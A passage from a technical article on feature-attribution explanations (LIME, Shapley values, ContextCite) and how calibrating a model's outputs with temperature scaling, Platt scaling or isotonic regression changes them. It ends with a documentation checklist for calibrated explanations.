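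Calibration makes an explanation reflect the data only partly, though. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index, observational Shapley values still gave that feature credit because it correlates with features the model did use. With a single temperature, if hiding a feature never changes the logits, it never changes the scaled probabilities either, so the feature's Shapley value stays at zero. ReCalX can give such a feature credit because its temperature depends on how much of the input the mask hides.

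A calibrated model can still rely on the wrong features, so calibrating first does not guarantee that explanations reflect reality, as Löfström and colleagues want them to. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) sets two minimum conditions for drawing conclusions about the data from an explanation: the sign of each weight should match the direction of the feature's real effect, and the relative sizes of the weights should match the features' relative importance. In a two-class model without interactions, temperature scaling changes neither the signs nor the order of LIME's weights, so it cannot correct a model that gets either wrong.

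*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved, partly because keeping masked inputs realistic requires a generative model, which also has to be checked. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) covers users who have a model's predictions but cannot query it, and who can therefore only get explanations that are true to the data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant the clearest. It treats all hidden features as independent, which favors explanations that are true to the model. Clarity is useful, but the analysts' rating is not evidence that the variant's explanations are correct.

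### A developer, a clinician and an auditor

A developer who wants to know why a model gave an odd score should explain the raw output, preferably the logits. Calibrating first could hide the overconfidence they are trying to trace.

A clinician who sees a calibrated risk of 0.80 needs weights from the same calibrated model, because weights from the uncalibrated model would explain a different estimate. A weight of 0.2 for a symptom describes how the estimate changes when the symptom is removed from the model's input. It does not mean that treating the symptom would lower the risk by 20 points.

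The auditor's case is less obvious. Suppose a system flags an image whenever the raw probability exceeds 0.97, which corresponds to a logit of 3.48. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that a threshold on the probability has an equivalent on the log-odds scale, although the Shapley values on the two scales differ. The same holds for temperature scaling in a two-class model. At $T=2.5$, the equivalent threshold is 0.80, and the system flags the same images.

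Applied to the three-segment example, this rule flags only the full image and the image with B and C visible. The table gives LIME weights for four possible targets, with all masks counted equally:

| What LIME explains | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.285 | 0.192 | 0.382 |
| Calibrated probability, T = 2.5 | 0.170 | 0.195 | 0.290 |
| Logit | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Flagged or not | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

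Segment A never affects whether the system flags the image, yet it ranks second in the explanation of the raw probability. The auditor should therefore explain the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, which LIME as defined by Ribeiro and colleagues allows. If every masked input falls on the same side of the threshold, all the weights will be zero. The logits are then the better target because they show how far each input is from the threshold.

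An operator who calibrates such a system must also convert the threshold. At $T=2.5$ the full image has a probability of 0.961, so a system that kept the old threshold of 0.97 would no longer flag it. With more than two classes, an exact conversion may not exist, because temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by their probability for a given class.

When the purpose of an audit is unclear, it is sensible to compute more than one version of the explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, compared interventional and observational Shapley values inside a fairness-auditing tool on four tasks based on US census data.

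### Explaining logits instead

Explaining logits avoids saturation and requires no labelled data. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends it wherever possible, because methods such as SHAP divide an output into a sum of contributions, and probabilities are generally not additive. Logits are often closer to additive, and in logistic regression they are a sum by design. A single temperature rescales all the logit weights equally, so a user who only wants to rank the features does not need to fit one.

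Logit weights are harder to read than probability weights. A logit weight of 1 multiplies the model's odds by 2.72, which adds 23 percentage points to a probability of 0.50 but only 3 to a probability of 0.95. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* accepts log-odds as a natural choice but notes that probabilities are often more useful for communicating findings.

The model's odds may also be miscalibrated. In the ten-prediction example, where the fitted temperature was 2.89, a logit weight of 1 multiplies the calibrated odds by only 1.41. Reading logit weights as real odds therefore still requires labelled data. The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains the log-odds of a linear model and the logit of a neural network, and compares features only within each model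 because the two scales differ.

Explaining logits instead of probabilities does not remove the errors caused by masking either. Suppose blacking out any patch of a brain scan lowers the tumour logit by 0.1, whatever the patch shows. LIME then adds 0.1 to every patch's weight in favour of "tumour", so a patch with a true effect of −0.05 gets a weight of +0.05 and appears to support the diagnosis. Removing this shift requires a correction fitted to masked inputs.

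Delaunay tested whether explaining log-odds instead of probabilities improves explanations in practice. He used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, to rank words by each measure in 100 texts, with six small language models that choose from fixed answers. He then deleted the top words in each ranking and measured how far the model's output fell. The probability-based ranking did slightly better when the fall was measured in probability, by 0.001 to 0.014, and the log-odds ranking did about 1% better when it was measured in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

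Larger differences appeared when Delaunay planted rules in the models' instructions, such as "classify as immediate if the note mentions saffron", so that the right explanation was known. Under an "either word" rule, the code words are redundant, like the two cues in the saturation example. LIME, fitted to probabilities, found the code words with a precision of 0.74 when there were two and 0.49 when there were three. Shapley values scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on both probabilities and log-odds. Saturation evidently hurt LIME, but Shapley values were accurate even without log-odds. Delaunay did not try LIME on log-odds, so it is unclear whether that would have helped.

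The scale did matter for detecting how two words interact. With two code words, using log-odds instead of probabilities raised the recovered share of "either word" rules from 0.877 to 0.975 but lowered that of "both words" rules from 1.000 to 0.911. Delaunay attributes the loss to noise near zero, where probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 are both negligible but their log-odds differ by 2.3. A user can tell which kind of rule applies by querying the model four times, with both words, each word alone, and neither. This identified the rule correctly in at least 98% of cases.

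Whether it is better to explain probabilities or logits also depends on the explanation method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on class activation maps, which locate the image regions that activate a class, did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

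### Log-odds for language models

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted LIME's approach to find which sentences in a prompt led a language model to a particular statement. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original statement each time, converts it to log-odds and fits a Lasso. The paper uses log-odds because they are unbounded, unlike probabilities, and so are a more natural target for a linear model. In the three-segment example, LIME's linear model exceeded the upper bound on probabilities when it gave the full image a "probability" of 1.20.

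Log-odds matter more here than in most image classification, because the probability of a long statement is tiny. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole statement has a probability of 0.005. If removing a sentence lowers each token's probability to 0.8, the statement's probability falls by only 0.005, to almost zero, but its log-odds fall by 5.9.

ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out on question answering and summarisation, using only 32 ablated prompts per explanation. The main experiments did not include a version fitted to raw probabilities, so they do not show how much fitting to log-odds helped.

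For very small probabilities, log-odds and log-probabilities are nearly equal, and later work often uses log-probabilities. *RepoShapley* (2026) calculates which retrieved pieces of code help a model complete a program. Using log-probability as the target worked better than using exact match with the correct code or similarity to it. Exact match gives no credit to a piece of code that makes the right answer more likely but isn't enough on its own to produce it.

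Other recent work has tried to reduce the computation such explanations need. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a method that uses a model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing text. It performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for every example. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of deleting each token. The number of model evaluations they need depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length of the prompt. Their guarantee requires the output to vary smoothly as tokens fade out, and they note that methods such as ContextCite have no formal guarantee.

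All of these methods explain the model's own behaviour. ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused the model to generate a statement, even if it misread them, rather than sentences that prove the statement true. Calibration has no obvious role here, because the probability of generating a statement is not an estimate of the chance that the statement is correct. Explaining that chance would require a separate correctness score and labelled answers to calibrate it.

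### Choosing a calibrator

A user who wants calibrated probabilities has to choose a method that keeps the differences between the model's outputs on perturbed inputs, because LIME uses them to build its explanation. In a two-class model, temperature scaling and Platt scaling keep these differences, but isotonic regression can erase them by assigning the same probability to a range of scores.

Suppose the head-and-background classifier has only ten labelled photographs at each of its four scores:

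| Visible | Score | Dogs among ten | Isotonic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Head | 0.7 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Background | 0.3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 4 | 0.35 |

Isotonic regression does not let the fitted probability fall as the score rises, so it merges the top two groups and the bottom two, because the counts in each pair are in the wrong order. LIME then gives the head a weight of 0.30 and the background a weight of zero. With the true frequencies from the original example (70%, 60%, 40% and 30%), the weights would be 0.3 and 0.1. Each pair has about a 40% chance of a tie or a reversed order when there are ten photographs per score. More data makes the steps finer, but neighbouring scores can still fall on the same one. A small change in score that crosses the edge of a step produces a weight that is too large.

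Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. Delaunay asked one language model to write its probabilities as text, and the model used only a few distinct values. Fitting a temperature raised the expected calibration error from 0.093 to 0.144, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.007.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested five calibrators, not including temperature scaling, on 21 kinds of classifier trained on two-class tabular datasets. Venn-Abers reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration (a smooth curve with three parameters) by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression slightly increased log loss but improved the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, probably because it can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than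 the Brier score does.

Calibration failed in many individual cases, which the averages do not show. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration and 63.2% for Venn-Abers. The Platt result is relevant to temperature scaling because the two methods are closely related. Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost and the pretrained model TabICL, seldom benefited from any calibrator and tended to rank higher without one.

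Some of the damage may come from training on fewer examples rather than from the calibrators. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration data for each calibrated model out of its training data, and they acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two effects. Calibrating a finished model with spare labelled data avoids this loss of training data.

Their results also show why calibration error alone is a poor basis for choosing. On one such measure, a classifier that ignored the features and always predicted the class frequencies scored best of the 21. Log loss on fresh data is a safer guide because it also penalises predictions that discard information.

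### Intervals around the weights

Calibrated Explanations, Löfström and colleagues' own method, also gives each weight an interval. It subtracts the average lower and upper Venn-Abers probabilities of the altered inputs from the original input's calibrated probability $p$:

$$w_0=p-\overline{p_0'},\qquad w_1=p-\overline{p_1'}$$

In the earlier diabetes example, the patient's probability was about 0.60 and glucose had a weight of 0.11. If the bounds for lower glucose values averaged 0.45 and 0.53, the interval for glucose would run from 0.07 to 0.15. The paper's interval for blood pressure includes zero, so that feature may not affect the prediction. LIME would report a single number for each feature.

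The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Both formulas use the single value $p$ for the original input, although Venn-Abers gives an interval for that too. The interval also doesn't show how much retraining the model on a different sample would change the weight, and that change can be as large as the weight itself.

Calibrated Explanations depends heavily on its calibration set. The examples need labels, must come from the same distribution as the cases to be explained, and must not have been used to train the model. For a numerical feature, the method also takes its replacement values from this set, at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the values on each side of a threshold. The smallest of the 25 datasets in Löfström and colleagues' experiments had only 104 rows to divide between training, calibration and testing.

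In return, the method needs far fewer queries than LIME. It changes only one feature at a time, which keeps the altered inputs closer to real cases but can make it miss redundant features. In Delaunay's "either word" tests, deleting one word at a time found the code words with a precision of only about 0.65. The method's first version handled two-class problems. According to *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), it now also covers multiclass problems and regression, where it can explain the probability that a quantity is below a threshold chosen by the user.

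### Data, refitting and records

Temperature scaling adds almost no computing time, since it only divides the logits. Other calibrators can take longer, and LIME has to run the calibrator for each of its 1,000 queries. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, Venn-Abers increased the processor time for predictions by 140% on average and Platt scaling by 47%. The figure for Platt scaling probably reflects software overhead, because the method computes only one extra sigmoid per prediction.

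Labelled data is usually the larger expense. If the developers used all their labelled examples for training, they have to collect more or retrain on fewer and keep the rest for calibration. New labels can also be slow to arrive. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and by then the pool of applicants may have changed.

Every new version of the model needs a newly fitted temperature. Suppose retraining halves the logits in the ten-prediction example from 4 to 2, while accuracy stays at 80%. The new model has a confidence of 0.88 and needs a temperature of 1.44. The old temperature of 2.89 would lower its confidence to 0.67, making an overconfident model underconfident. A change in the data can also make a temperature obsolete, even if the model stays the same, as happened when researchers applied temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays to another.

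Refitting the temperature also changes the explanations, even when the model stays the same. Moving from $T=1$ to $T=2.5$ takes segment A from second place to third. Anyone who compares explanations from different months needs to know which temperature each one used, or they may mistake a new calibration for a change in the model. In effect, the organisation has to document two models, the deployed one and the calibrated one.

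MCal makes this problem more serious because it can change the predicted class. Sridhar and colleagues present the corrected model as a drop-in replacement for the original in any explanation method, so the method may explain a prediction that the deployed system never made.

### A short checklist

A calibrated explanation should come with the following information:

- the output that LIME explained (raw probability, calibrated probability, logit or final decision) and the class
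- the calibrator, its fitted values, the model version, and the number, source and date of the labelled examples
- the stand-in for masked features, and whether the calibration data included masked inputs
- log loss and calibration error before and after, on fresh data, for both clean and masked inputs
- any change in the top features compared with an explanation of the logits that uses the same masks

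It makes sense to skip calibration in these cases:

- The aim is to debug the raw scores or to audit decisions based on them.
- Only the ranking of features matters, and the logits are available.
- The labelled examples are too few, or come from a different population.
- Calibration does not improve log loss on fresh masked inputs.
- Masking pushes the model towards one class, which no temperature can correct.
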